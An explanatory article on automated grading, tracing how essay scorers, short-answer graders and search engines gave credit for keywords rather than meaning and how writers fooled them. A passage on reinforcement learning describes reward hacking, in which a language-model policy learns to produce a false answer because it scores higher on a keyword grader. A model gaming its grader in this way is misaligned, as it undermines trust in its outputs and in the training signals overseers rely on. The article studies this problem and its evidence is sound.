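# Credit for keywords and credit for meaning in automated grading, from essay scorers to rubric verifiers

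## What separates credit for keywords from credit for meaning?

Automated grading is the scoring of written text by computer programs. Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, began the field in the 1960s by scoring student essays. Researchers and companies have since built graders for short exam answers, web pages, machine-written summaries and the output of language models. Many of these graders gave credit when the expected words appeared, whether or not the text was right. The difference between credit for keywords and credit for meaning now matters for rubric verifiers, which are language models that check answers against lists of criteria. Developers use their verdicts to train other models.

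A text gets keyword-level credit for containing expected words or topics, and meaning-level credit for stating the required claim, in whatever words. Suppose a science test asks why a helium balloon rises. The reference answer, a model answer the teacher wrote in advance, is "A helium balloon rises because helium is less dense than air". The simplest possible grader looks for the keywords *helium*, *dense* and *air*, and gives a point for each one it finds.

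| Student's answer | Correct? | Keywords found | Word overlap with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It weighs less than the air it displaces" | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0.21 |
| "A helium balloon rises because helium is more dense than air" | No | 3 of 3 | 0.82 |
| "helium, dense, air" | No claim at all | 3 of 3 | 0.30 |

The paraphrase comes last, although it is arguably better physics than the reference answer, since a balloon with a heavy enough skin stays on the ground even when it is full of helium. The final column uses a slightly more refined measure, Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. This lowers the bare list's score but ranks the reversal far ahead, because the reversal differs from the reference answer by a single word. Under either method, any pass mark low enough to admit the paraphrase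 also admits the two bad answers.

The reversal and the word list receive unearned credit, which is credit for something the text does not say or gets wrong. The paraphrase receives missed credit, which means the grader withholds points from a correct text because its wording was not on the list. Graders of every kind make both errors, and making a grader stricter mostly replaces unearned credit with missed credit. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three large language models score 996 school science answers that already had official labels. At the same pass mark, GPT passed 77 incorrect answers and failed 77 correct ones. Qianwen, which was stricter, passed only 44 incorrect answers but failed 125 correct ones, half of all the correct answers.

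### From matching words to checking a claim

A grader that records only which words occur cannot determine what an answer claims, because "helium is less dense than air" and "air is less dense than helium" contain exactly the same words. A range of methods lies between that kind of grader and a careful human reader. A single model for scoring short exam answers, built by Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014) in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, covers much of that range.

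The lowest level of the scale is matching the words themselves. Higgins and colleagues loosened this a little by also comparing word stems, so that "rises" and "rising" count as the same word, and short sequences of letters, so that a misspelled word can still match.

The next method compares topics and concepts rather than words. A topic model learns which words tend to occur together across many answers and describes each new answer by its mixture of topics. If enough students write about weight and displacement when they explain balloons, the paraphrase can now get credit. But the reversal and the word list are about the same topic, so moving from words to topics recovers some missed credit and removes almost no unearned credit. The unearned credit is easy to overlook when a grader has become more tolerant of paraphrase.

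To catch the reversal, a grader has to check how the answer connects the concepts. Higgins and colleagues did this with grammatical dependencies, which are pairs of words together with the relation between them, such as "less" modifying "dense". Zhao and Li had language models give separate scores for concept coverage (whether the answer includes the required concepts) and relation accuracy (whether it connects them correctly). For all three models, relation accuracy correlated more strongly than concept coverage with the official correct-or-incorrect label (.651 against .606 for GPT, .605 against .587 for DeepSeek and .590 against .493 for Qianwen). The gaps are not large, perhaps because the same model produced both scores or because students who name the right concepts usually connect them correctly too.

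At the far end, the grader checks the exact claim. This includes checking that the text does not also contradict it, because a student can hedge by writing both that helium is less dense than air and that it is more dense. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) simulated such mixed answers to medical exam questions by combining a correct response with a plausible wrong one. The exam's scoring guidelines treat these answers as incorrect.

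The two kinds of credit differ by degree, then, and credit for meaning has no clear boundary. Most teachers would accept "helium is lighter than air" as the required claim, but a strict physicist might want the words "per unit of volume". Someone has to decide how much the content can vary and still count as the same meaning, and a grader can misjudge that even when it understands the answer.

Fragments raise a similar difficulty. Haller, Aldea and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning*, want graders to detect students who submit incoherent strings of keywords, but also to infer complete answers from fragments, since honest students often write in notes. The fragment "Less dense than air" deserves full marks, yet it differs from the bare list of keywords by only a few words.

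### Why keywords work as well as they do

Keyword matching still has some value, despite the balloon example. Most students who write "dense" in answer to this question have learned something about density, and most who have learned nothing write something else. The words are evidence of knowledge as long as nobody is writing to please the grader.

The words in an answer can be strong evidence of the score a human marker would give it. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation funded a public competition to score short answers to ten questions from American state tests, and 256 teams took part. Four of the five prize-winning systems relied almost entirely on which words and letter sequences an answer contained. The winner, Luis Tandalla, added hand-written patterns for key concepts and finished only slightly ahead of the rest. Higgins and colleagues then used the same data to measure how much richer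 features help. They measured agreement with human markers using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more than small ones. Words, stems and letter sequences alone reached .745, and adding topics, length, grammar, dependencies and all the other features raised this to .758.

How well a grader can score answers by their words alone depends on the question. Automated scoring did well, both in absolute terms and relative to the human markers, on two of the ten questions, which asked students to list specific biological concepts or processes. The programs lagged behind on two others, which asked students to draw a conclusion from a reading passage and support it with examples. Credit for keywords and credit for meaning are nearly the same when the answer is a list of names, but they differ when the question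 asks about a cause, as the balloon question does.

Zhao and Li report a wider gap for science answers. They measure each method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives .5. Answer length reached .585, Jaccard word overlap .741, and the language models .872 to .909. Word overlap therefore ranks the correct answer higher about three times in four, which makes it a useful signal but a poor basis for a student's mark.

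### Agreement with markers and validity

Developers usually test a grader by comparing its scores with those of human markers. High agreement is different from validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the skill or knowledge the test is meant to measure. Page called the intrinsic quality a "trin" and its measurable stand-in, or proxy, a "prox".

Agreement with human markers does not establish validity, because a proxy can agree with them for the wrong reason. In a hypothetical class of 100 students answering the balloon question, 50 state the claim in the expected words, 40 do not know the answer and do not use the keywords, five paraphrase the claim correctly without the keywords, and five use the keywords but get the relation backwards. A grader that passes every answer containing all three keywords agrees with a careful marker on 90 of the 100 answers, and both pass 55 students.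 These figures do not show that the grader checks only for keywords, because keyword use and correctness differ in only ten answers.

Essay length is the classic real example. Higgins and colleagues note that Page's work had already shown that length correlates strongly with human ratings, though it has little to do with the skills a writing test is meant to measure. They argue for including grammatical features even where these barely improve agreement with human ratings, because the official scoring guides cover more than word choice, and because students will learn to produce relevant vocabulary if that is enough to score well.

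Human marks are also open to question. *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text Mining Methods* (2018) conjectures that a person with a large pile of answers may drift towards spotting keywords "rather than 'reading for meaning'". If this is right, a program that copies the marker also copies the shortcut, which raises its agreement with the marker. The same paper acknowledges that its own system "mirrors human scoring, and knows nothing about correct scoring". Higgins and colleagues wondered whether the second human marker in the 2012 data had always worked independently of the first, because on some questions the two agreed far more closely than in earlier studies, with a kappa as high as .970.

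Consistency is even weaker evidence that a grader credits meaning. Zhao and Li ran each language model three times over the same answers and found that DeepSeek was the most stable from run to run, while GPT's scores matched the official labels best. A keyword counter is more stable than any of them, but it will give the reversed answer three points out of three every time.

### What changes when writers aim at the score

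If the 40 students who do not know why balloons rise find out how the grader works, and all write "helium, dense, air", the grader passes 95 students instead of 55. Its agreement with the careful marker drops from 90 answers to 50, even though neither the program nor the students' knowledge of physics has changed.

Optimization pressure is the effort that a writer or a training process puts into raising a score. Higgins and colleagues expected that when test-takers look for simple ways to score well, superficial features would stop tracking the skill behind them. The damage varies by question. The medical exam researchers also simulated students with no relevant knowledge, who sampled words at random from the description of the patient or handed in a summary of the case. These answers overlapped considerably with the correct ones on one question, but differed clearly from them on another,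 where a grader would have had a better chance of spotting them.

The general principle, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy and is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examined Britain's unhappy experience with a system of monetary control adopted in 1971. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) states the law as the tendency of a pattern that has held steadily in past statistics "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to a first-person account that a blog reposted without attribution as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and the relationship then broke down worst for that measure. The account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway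 line". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Hennessy and Goodhart turned the remark into a model that fits graders rather well. A statistician fits a scoring formula to old, unmanipulated data and publishes it. The people it will score then put effort into shifting their measured features to raise their results. If a feature has weight *β* in the formula, and shifting it by an amount *a* takes effort *ca*²/2, the best shift is *β*/*c*, which inflates the score by *β*²/*c*. People therefore shift a feature most when its weight is high and shifting it takes little effort, and writing the word "dense" takes very little.

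In the simplest version of the model, everyone inflates their score by the same amount, so a statistician who knows the costs can subtract it. A flat deduction can't correct scores based on a keyword list, because students gain different amounts from adding the listed words. A student who knows the answer has usually written them already and gains nothing, while a student who knows nothing gains three points.

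Training a language model can create the same pressure without anybody deciding to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and a grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, whatever scores well becomes more common, even if the policy doesn't understand the grader.

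Suppose a policy answers the balloon question with the correct paraphrase half the time and with the reversal the other half, for an average keyword score of two points. Training can raise that average to three by making the policy always give the reversal, but the share of correct answers then falls from one half to zero. This is an example of reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, across all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, which would make the proxy useless as a guide. The theorem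 shows that hacking is possible, but not how often it will happen in training. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for some restricted sets of policies.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term a little more broadly, to include policies that bypass the intended goal as well as those that make things worse. It traces the problem to compression. A grader reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so very different answers end up with the same score. The reference answer about the balloon earns three points, and so does its reversal. If a policy can write both, the keyword score doesn't favour the true sentence over the false one.

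## How did essay-scoring programs match teachers' marks, and how were they fooled?

Page began Project Essay Grade, the first essay-scoring program, at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. It reduced every essay to 30 numbers, none of which recorded what the essay claimed. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) explains why this might work anyway. Teachers care about qualities such as "aptness of word choice", which the paper calls trins and which the computers of the time could not measure. But students who choose their words well probably use more uncommon words, so a program can use the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones as a substitute measure, or prox.

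### Thirty counts and four teachers

Page's team collected 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school, and at least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of each one. The researchers then listed features that might go with good marks and wrote programs to measure them. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 did the counting. The last step was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights for which a weighted sum of the features comes closest to the teachers' marks:

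predicted mark = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₃₀*x*₃₀

Here *x*₁ to *x*₃₀ are the features of one essay, such as its number of commas, and *b*₁ to *b*₃₀ are their weights. The weights came from marks teachers had already given, so nobody had to decide how much credit a comma deserved.

| Feature of the essay | Correlation with teachers' marks |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 |
| Average word length | .51 |
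| Number of commas | .34 |
| Length in words | .32 |
| Number of paragraphs | .06 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 |
| Apostrophes | −.23 |
| Words from a list of common words | −.48 |

Average word length predicted the marks more than twice as well as spelling errors did. Essays with more apostrophes tended to get lower marks, presumably because students who write informally use more contractions. Together the 30 features had a multiple correlation of .71 with the teachers' pooled judgment, so they accounted for about half the variation in it. By May 1967 a newer version of the program had reached about .77.

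With 30 weights to adjust and only 272 essays, some of this success could have been luck. Page therefore fitted the weights to one set of 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students, which four human judges also graded. Page published the correlations between every pair of judges in a table titled "Which One is the Computer?", with the computer and the four humans labelled A to E.

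| Judge | Lowest correlation with another judge | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .44 (with D) | .57 (with E) | .51 |
| B | .51 (with A) | .61 (with E) | .55 |
| C | .48 (with D) | .53 (with B) | .50 |
| D | .44 (with A) | .59 (with E) | .52 |
| E | .49 (with C) | .61 (with B) | .57 |

Nobody could tell the computer from the human judges by these numbers, but the judges agreed so loosely with each other that this wasn't a very hard test to pass. A correlation of .44 means that two judges shared about a fifth of the variation in their marks, and even .61 means they shared little more than a third.

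Critics told Page that a machine might grade mechanics but would fail on originality. So in 1966 Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay, and tried to predict the ratings from the same 30 features. After corrections for chance and for the teachers' inconsistency, the correlations were .78 for ideas, .78 for creativity, .77 for style, .69 for mechanics and .64 for organization. Page concluded that the difficulty with creativity lay in the human ratings rather than in the program. This seems too generous to the program, because none of the 30 features could detect an original idea, yet they predicted creativity better than mechanics, the trait closest to what the program counted. Perhaps inventive students also used longer words, or perhaps teachers who liked an essay rated it highly on everything. In either case, the features measured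 something that accompanied creativity in sincere essays.

Page acknowledged that the programs used little of the text and had "largely ignored order and sequence", although word order constantly matters to a human reader. Shuffling an essay's words would not change its length, average word length or share of common words. Page defended the shortcut by comparing grading with machine translation, which was then doing badly. A translator must account for every nuance of a text, while a grader can work from part of it. That defence is reasonable if the writers don't know which part the grader uses.

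For history, philosophy or science essays, Page proposed a much more ambitious program that would grade content. It would parse each sentence, work out what the pronouns referred to, and break the essay down into elementary propositions and the relations between them, such as cause. It would attach a cluster of synonyms to each word, then do the same to a master essay and count the matches, with less credit for more distant synonyms. In effect, this grader would have given credit for meaning. It would have rejected the reversed balloon answer, because the proposition that helium is denser than air matches nothing in the reference answer. But Page acknowledged that four of its most important routines were far from perfected in any existing program.

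### Comparing content without word order

By the late 1990s a commercial grader did compare the content of essays, although by a much simpler route. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, from a company called Knowledge Analysis Technologies that Pearson Education later bought, used latent semantic analysis. This method infers which words are related from the passages they occur in. It starts from a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each passage. A toy version with three passages might look like this:

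| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cardiac | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blood | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tariff | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| trade | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Heart" and "cardiac" never occur in the same passage, so a program that compares their rows finds no similarity. Latent semantic analysis next uses a calculation called singular value decomposition to approximate the matrix as closely as possible in fewer dimensions. If it keeps two dimensions instead of three, the rows for "heart" and "cardiac" both become (0.5, 0.5, 0), because both words occur alongside "blood". The row for "tariff" doesn't change. Real systems work with many thousands of passages and typically keep a few hundred dimensions.

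Each word now has a vector, which is simply its row of numbers, and the program represents an essay by adding up the vectors of its words, usually with less weight on very common ones. It compares two essays *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between two essays' vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and around 0 if the essays are unrelated. A new essay gets a content score similar to the marks given to the previously marked essays closest to it.

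This recovers a good deal of missed credit, since a student can now write "cardiac" where another essay has "heart". But an essay's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, so rearranging the words doesn't change it. Opposites are also a problem. "Expand" and "diminish" appear in similar passages, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the vector.

Tim McGee, who ran a college writing program, discovered these consequences in 2001 without knowing the mathematics. In *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, he wanted to find out what the company meant when it advertised technology that "understands the meaning of text". He altered three sample essays from the public demonstration page on the company's website to see whether their scores would change.

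One essay, on how the heart circulates blood, had scored 4 out of 5 for content. McGee put its 13 sentences in reverse order, and the scores stayed the same. Another, on the Great Depression, had the top content score of 5. McGee inverted the facts throughout its 24 sentences. In the altered version, Roosevelt was a radical instead of a moderate and set out to "diminish" opportunity in business instead of expanding it. Again, every score stayed the same. For the last test, McGee scrambled an essay about language loss after a stroke until it was gibberish, with sentences such as "I would fasten his angular gyrus to his occipital lobe". Its content score fell from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale, but its mechanics score rose from 6 to 7, so the overall score did not change.

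Three essays from a demonstration page can't provide an error rate, but the first result should hold for any essay whose sentences are reordered, because the program adds word vectors and their order doesn't change the sum. The Great Depression essay shows the same problem as the reversed balloon answer, on a larger scale. The company could fairly tell customers that the program didn't rely on keywords, but the program only gave credit for the right topic instead of the right words. McGee tried the altered essays again four years later and got the same scores.

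### How e-rater used vocabulary and length

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) is the American organization behind the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, and the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Its essay grader, e-rater, has been in use since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes how the second version works in far more detail than competitors gave about their own programs.

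Two of its ten features concern the topic. They rest on the expectation that good essays on a question resemble one another in their choice of words, and that poor essays do too. Human readers first mark a sample of essays from 1 to 6. For each of the six marks, e-rater then gives every word a weight:

weight = (*F* / *F*max) × log(*N* / *n*)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the sample essays with that mark, and *F*max is the count for the most frequent word in those essays. *N* is the total number of sample essays, and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every essay has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. A word gets a high weight for a mark if it appears often in essays with that mark but appears in few essays overall. E-rater weights the words of a new essay in a similar way, then calculates six cosines, one for each mark. These give two features: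 the mark whose vocabulary the essay most resembles, and how closely the essay resembles the vocabulary of the top essays.

Les Perelman, who directed writing programs at MIT and became a persistent critic of essay scoring, gave the example of the word "entrepreneurship". If many of the best sample essays contain it, a new essay scores higher for containing it too, whether or not the sentence around it makes sense. The programs were giving credit for keywords chosen statistically, which Perelman called "buzz" words in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*.

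The topical features accounted for only about 15% of the total weight on average. The largest weights went to two features, organization and development. E-rater scores organization by dividing the essay into parts such as a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion, and checking how far the essay falls short of a standard five-paragraph essay. Development is the average length of those parts. Attali and Burstein had tried to keep the features fairly independent of essay length, but the number of parts multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the essay. According to Perelman, two ETS researchers later found that a simple word count could replace both features.

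Two more features measured how rare and how long the words were, and both had been among Page's most successful proxes forty years earlier. The remaining four counted errors and weaknesses in grammar, usage, mechanics and style relative to the essay's length.

Length predicts an essay's mark better when students have less time to write. Perelman gathered figures from several sources and found that length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes to write about a subject they had not prepared. With an hour it accounted for about 20%, and with 72 hours for 10% or less. For untimed essays in a university psychology course it was 1.7%. A student who can fill two pages in 25 minutes probably writes more fluently than one who can't, so length in a short exam is evidence of fluency, but it doesn't show whether the student has said anything meaningful.

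ETS eventually found that e-rater could match GRE readers without checking for the expected words, apart from some filters for off-topic essays. One study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) compared a version of e-rater fitted separately to each question, including its topical vocabulary, with a generic version that left that vocabulary out. On essays in which students argue about a general issue, the generic version correlated .79 with a human reader and the version with topical vocabulary .80, while two human readers correlated .74. On essays that criticize a given argument, the corresponding correlations were .76, .79 and .79. The GRE adopted the generic version.

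The researchers concluded that content had not been an important consideration in the human scores. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, offers a possible reason. It argues that computers match human markers because testing organizations train the markers to score like computers, for instance by telling them not to judge whether an essay's information is accurate. If markers ignore accuracy, a program can match their scores without checking facts.

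Other evidence in e-rater's favour doesn't depend on its agreement with human scores for the same essays. About 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and handed in samples of their university coursework, which trained readers marked. The coursework marks correlated .24 with e-rater's scores for the GRE essays, .31 with one human reader's scores and .38 with the scores of two readers combined. All three correlations are low, but e-rater's scores did carry some information about how people write outside the exam, if less than a human reader's.

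### What invited writers could get away with

ETS also asked people to try to fool its grader, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays on four GRE questions. They received a description of e-rater's methods, including particular cue words it looked for. Their task was to write, for each question, one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know the writers' specific intentions, marked every essay on the usual scale from 1 to 6.

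Getting unearned credit was much easier than losing deserved credit. Writers expected 30 essays to score too high, and 26 of them did. Eight scored at least two points above the readers' average, three of them by three points or more. Of the 24 essays that writers expected to score too low, only ten did, none by more than two points.

| | Ordinary GRE essays | Essays written to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
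| Two readers within one point of each other | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater within one point of the readers | 93% | 65% |

The column for ordinary essays comes from the study of prospective graduate students. The comparison is rough, because the second set is small and mixes essays meant to score too high with essays meant to score too low. Still, on the essays written to fool the program, the readers' agreement fell by seven percentage points and e-rater's by 28. Testing only ordinary essays would have missed most of the difference between the readers and e-rater.

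The tricks that worked best were simple. One writer repeated paragraphs several times. Another repeated a paragraph but reworded its first sentence, changed a few key words and shuffled the rest. Copying a paragraph makes an essay longer without changing its average word length, its share of rare words or the direction of its word vector. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic but included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to NCTE's summary, some essays that used key phrases from the question and merely agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse got a 6 from e-rater but very low marks from the readers. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved.

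Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not evaluate writing accurately if it were the only scorer in an important exam. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS changed later versions of the program to flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human readers.

### Essays with no meaning at all

Defenders of essay scoring could reply that only experts had fooled e-rater and that ordinary students could not. To test this, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weekly meetings in 2014. The program doesn't understand what it writes. It takes one to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays, which discusses theatre, includes the sentence "Simulation is not the only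 thing an orbital implodes".

The team submitted BABEL's essays to e-rater through a GRE practice website, where anyone could pay to have an essay scored. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that 16 of 38 essays received the top score of 6, and that 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. It also lists the length and score of each essay, and the relationship between the two is almost perfectly regular.

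| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

No essay scored below 4, except one of 1,071 words, which exceeded the limit of about 1,000 and received a 0 with a warning about its length. The team made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs at random, so the paragraphs had no sensible order. On the practice site, the feedback for high-scoring nonsense was that it "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

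Since the essays were nonsense at every length, the difference between a 4 and a 6 can't have come from their content. Length, rare words and clean sentence structure were together enough for a high score, but the experiment doesn't show how many points length alone was worth, because BABEL supplied the other two throughout. A short, excellent text can also score too low. When Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated essay scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, it got 2s and 3s.

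ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, used BABEL to generate 106,239 essays for 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warnings went off. A 2016 version added features for coherence, grammar and the use of source material. It lowered many of the scores to 3 on three of the five writing tasks, hardly changed them on a fourth, and did not change them on the fifth, which asks students to compare two sources.

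### Flags, memorized text and the human reader

E-rater flags essays whose automatic score is probably unreliable, such as those that repeat themselves, copy the question or are off topic. ETS calls these flags advisories, and in important exams the flagged essays normally go to a human. Advisories work well on obvious cases. In one trial described by Wendler and Bridgeman, a combination of them caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had given a 0. But one of the off-topic filters is itself a keyword test. It flags essays that share very little vocabulary with the question, so a student who rambles in the right vocabulary passes it. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and a human would score differently.

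Cahill and colleagues added an advisory for BABEL. They trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from sincere essays with similar scores, using e-rater's own feature values. It sorted 41,260 new essays without a mistake. It wrongly flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 essays from real exams (the abstract gives 76, but the breakdown by task adds up to 90). Human readers had given all but one of those flagged essays a 1, a 0 or no score.

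The perfect result is less reassuring than it looks because the classifier can recognize BABEL without checking whether a sentence makes sense. BABEL's words were so rare that its values on that feature didn't overlap at all with those of sincere essays, so the classifier can identify it by its excess of the qualities that e-rater rewards. A student who used a moderate number of rare words to say nothing would not stand out like this. Cahill and colleagues knew they had dealt with only one strategy and noted that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable text might be harder to spot. They also tried a more general measure, the average cosine between the word vectors for every pair of words in an essay, which is low when the words have little to do with each other. It separated BABEL from sincere writers well on four tasks, but the two groups' values overlapped considerably on the task with two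 sources. Even where the measure works, it only tests whether an essay keeps to related words, so the inverted Great Depression essay would pass.

They also answered that the threat is artificial, because students are unlikely to produce such text in an exam. Perelman agrees that nobody can use BABEL in an exam and says it was only ever a research tool. The two sides disagree about whether students can learn milder forms of the same strategies, such as padding an essay and memorizing long words.

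One ETS experiment suggests that using a few longer, rarer words does little to raise a score. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with such synonyms, and between 80 and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The objection seems fair, since a coached student could use many more and would also write a longer essay, but neither side has shown how much an ordinary student gains from a full course of coaching.

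The best evidence on coaching comes from ETS's own comparisons of human and automatic scores. For most groups of GRE candidates, the average human and e-rater scores were nearly identical. But for candidates from mainland China, e-rater's average was more than half a standard deviation higher. In 2012 the ETS researchers Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali suggested, in a passage that Perelman quotes, that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorize "large chunks of text". Human readers mark down a memorized passage when they recognize that it is somewhat off topic, while e-rater gives it a high score because it is grammatical and well organized.

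They offered this only as a possible explanation, and another ETS study found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and overvalued long essays. Those faults could raise second-language writers' scores even without coaching. But the gap did not appear in other Asian countries or in Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, so Chinese speakers' difficulties with English can hardly be the whole cause. ETS clearly regarded memorized answers as a problem, because it began writing variants of its GRE questions that require a response to one specific aspect of the topic. Students were coached to write to a formula before e-rater existed. In the early 1980s, readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a whole batch in which the paragraphs used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, and they saw at once that somebody had taught the students to do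 it.

Students can therefore game the program with memorized text instead of a nonsense generator. They can use it in any exam room, each sentence makes sense, and no detector trained on BABEL's output would catch it. Whether it raises a student's final score depends on how the exam combines the program's score with the human reader's.

In 2014 the GRE used e-rater only as a check. A trained reader marked each essay, and if e-rater's score differed, a second reader marked it too. The final score came entirely from human marks. ETS's researchers had recommended this rule partly because of the gap for mainland China, since averaging the human and e-rater scores would have included the program's bias in the final score. But by March 2020, according to Perelman, ETS's website said the final score was the average of the human's and e-rater's scores if the two closely agreed. Suppose every human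 reader gives a memorized essay a 3, e-rater gives it a 4, and a one-point gap counts as close agreement. The student would receive a 3 under the 2014 rule and a 3.5 under the 2020 rule.

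## What did search engines do when pages were written to match queries?

A search engine is a grader in the sense that it scores each page against a query, the words somebody types into the search box, and lists the highest-scoring pages first. Web publishers could test this grader more easily than students could test e-rater. Students could pay a practice site to score a few essays, but publishers could change a page, wait for a search engine to process it again and look up its new position for free. A better position brought more visitors and often more money. The early engines scored pages mostly by their words, and publishers soon learned to add the words people searched for.

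### How word matching scores a page

The basic measure, TF-IDF, multiplies two numbers, much as e-rater's word weights did. Term frequency (TF) is the share of a page's words that match a given query word, and inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that few pages contain. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's 2005 survey of the tricks publishers used, gives an example. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its TF is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in a collection contain "apple", its IDF is 10, although many systems take the logarithm. The page earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for "apple", and its score for a query is the sum of its points for each query word.

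Under this formula, a publisher who replaces six more of the 30 words with "apple" doubles the score. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, puts a limit on this. It rests on the idea that a page either is or isn't about the thing a word names, and that each occurrence of the word is a piece of evidence. By the tenth "apple" the page is almost certainly about apples, so an eleventh adds very little. Ignoring page length, a word that occurs *tf* times earns

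credit = IDF × (*k*₁ + 1) × *tf* / (*k*₁ + *tf*)

The constant *k*₁ controls how soon the credit levels off. With *k*₁ = 1.2 and an IDF of 1, the numbers are:

| Occurrences of the word | Credit if every occurrence counts equally | Credit under BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.17 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

But the ceiling applies to each word separately, and the engine adds up the credit for different words. Suppose somebody searches for "cheap flights Lisbon" and the three words have the same IDF. A page that repeats only "Lisbon" a thousand times gets slightly less than 2.2. A page that contains each word once gets 3, whether it sells flights or only lists the words. A page can therefore keep raising its BM25 score by adding more of the words people search for, even though repeating any one of them adds almost nothing after a few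 occurrences.

The full formula makes very long pages less competitive. It multiplies *k*₁ by (1 − *b*) + *b* × (page length / average length), where *b* is a number between 0 and 1. With *b* = 0.75, a word that occurs once on a page ten times the average length scores about 0.21, compared with 1 on a page of average length. A publisher who pastes a whole dictionary into one page therefore gets little credit for any single word. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that the trick can still work for obscure queries, because hardly any other pages contain the words.

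### Stuffed, hidden and copied words

Keyword stuffing means filling a page with popular search words that have little to do with the rest of it. By 2005, some publishers were repeating a few words to rank higher for one query, while others were adding thousands of unrelated words to match as many queries as possible. Some copied a news article and scattered search words through it at random, which helped hide the repetition from filters. Others joined sentences from several sources so that the page might match a query on any of their topics.

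Search engines gave extra weight to a page's title, so publishers also filled titles with keywords. The keywords meta tag, a line in a page's code where the author lists its topics for search engines, was even more convenient because visitors never see it. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page reported that such metadata had largely failed because publishers abused any text that readers would not see. Search engines responded by giving the meta tag little weight or ignoring it.

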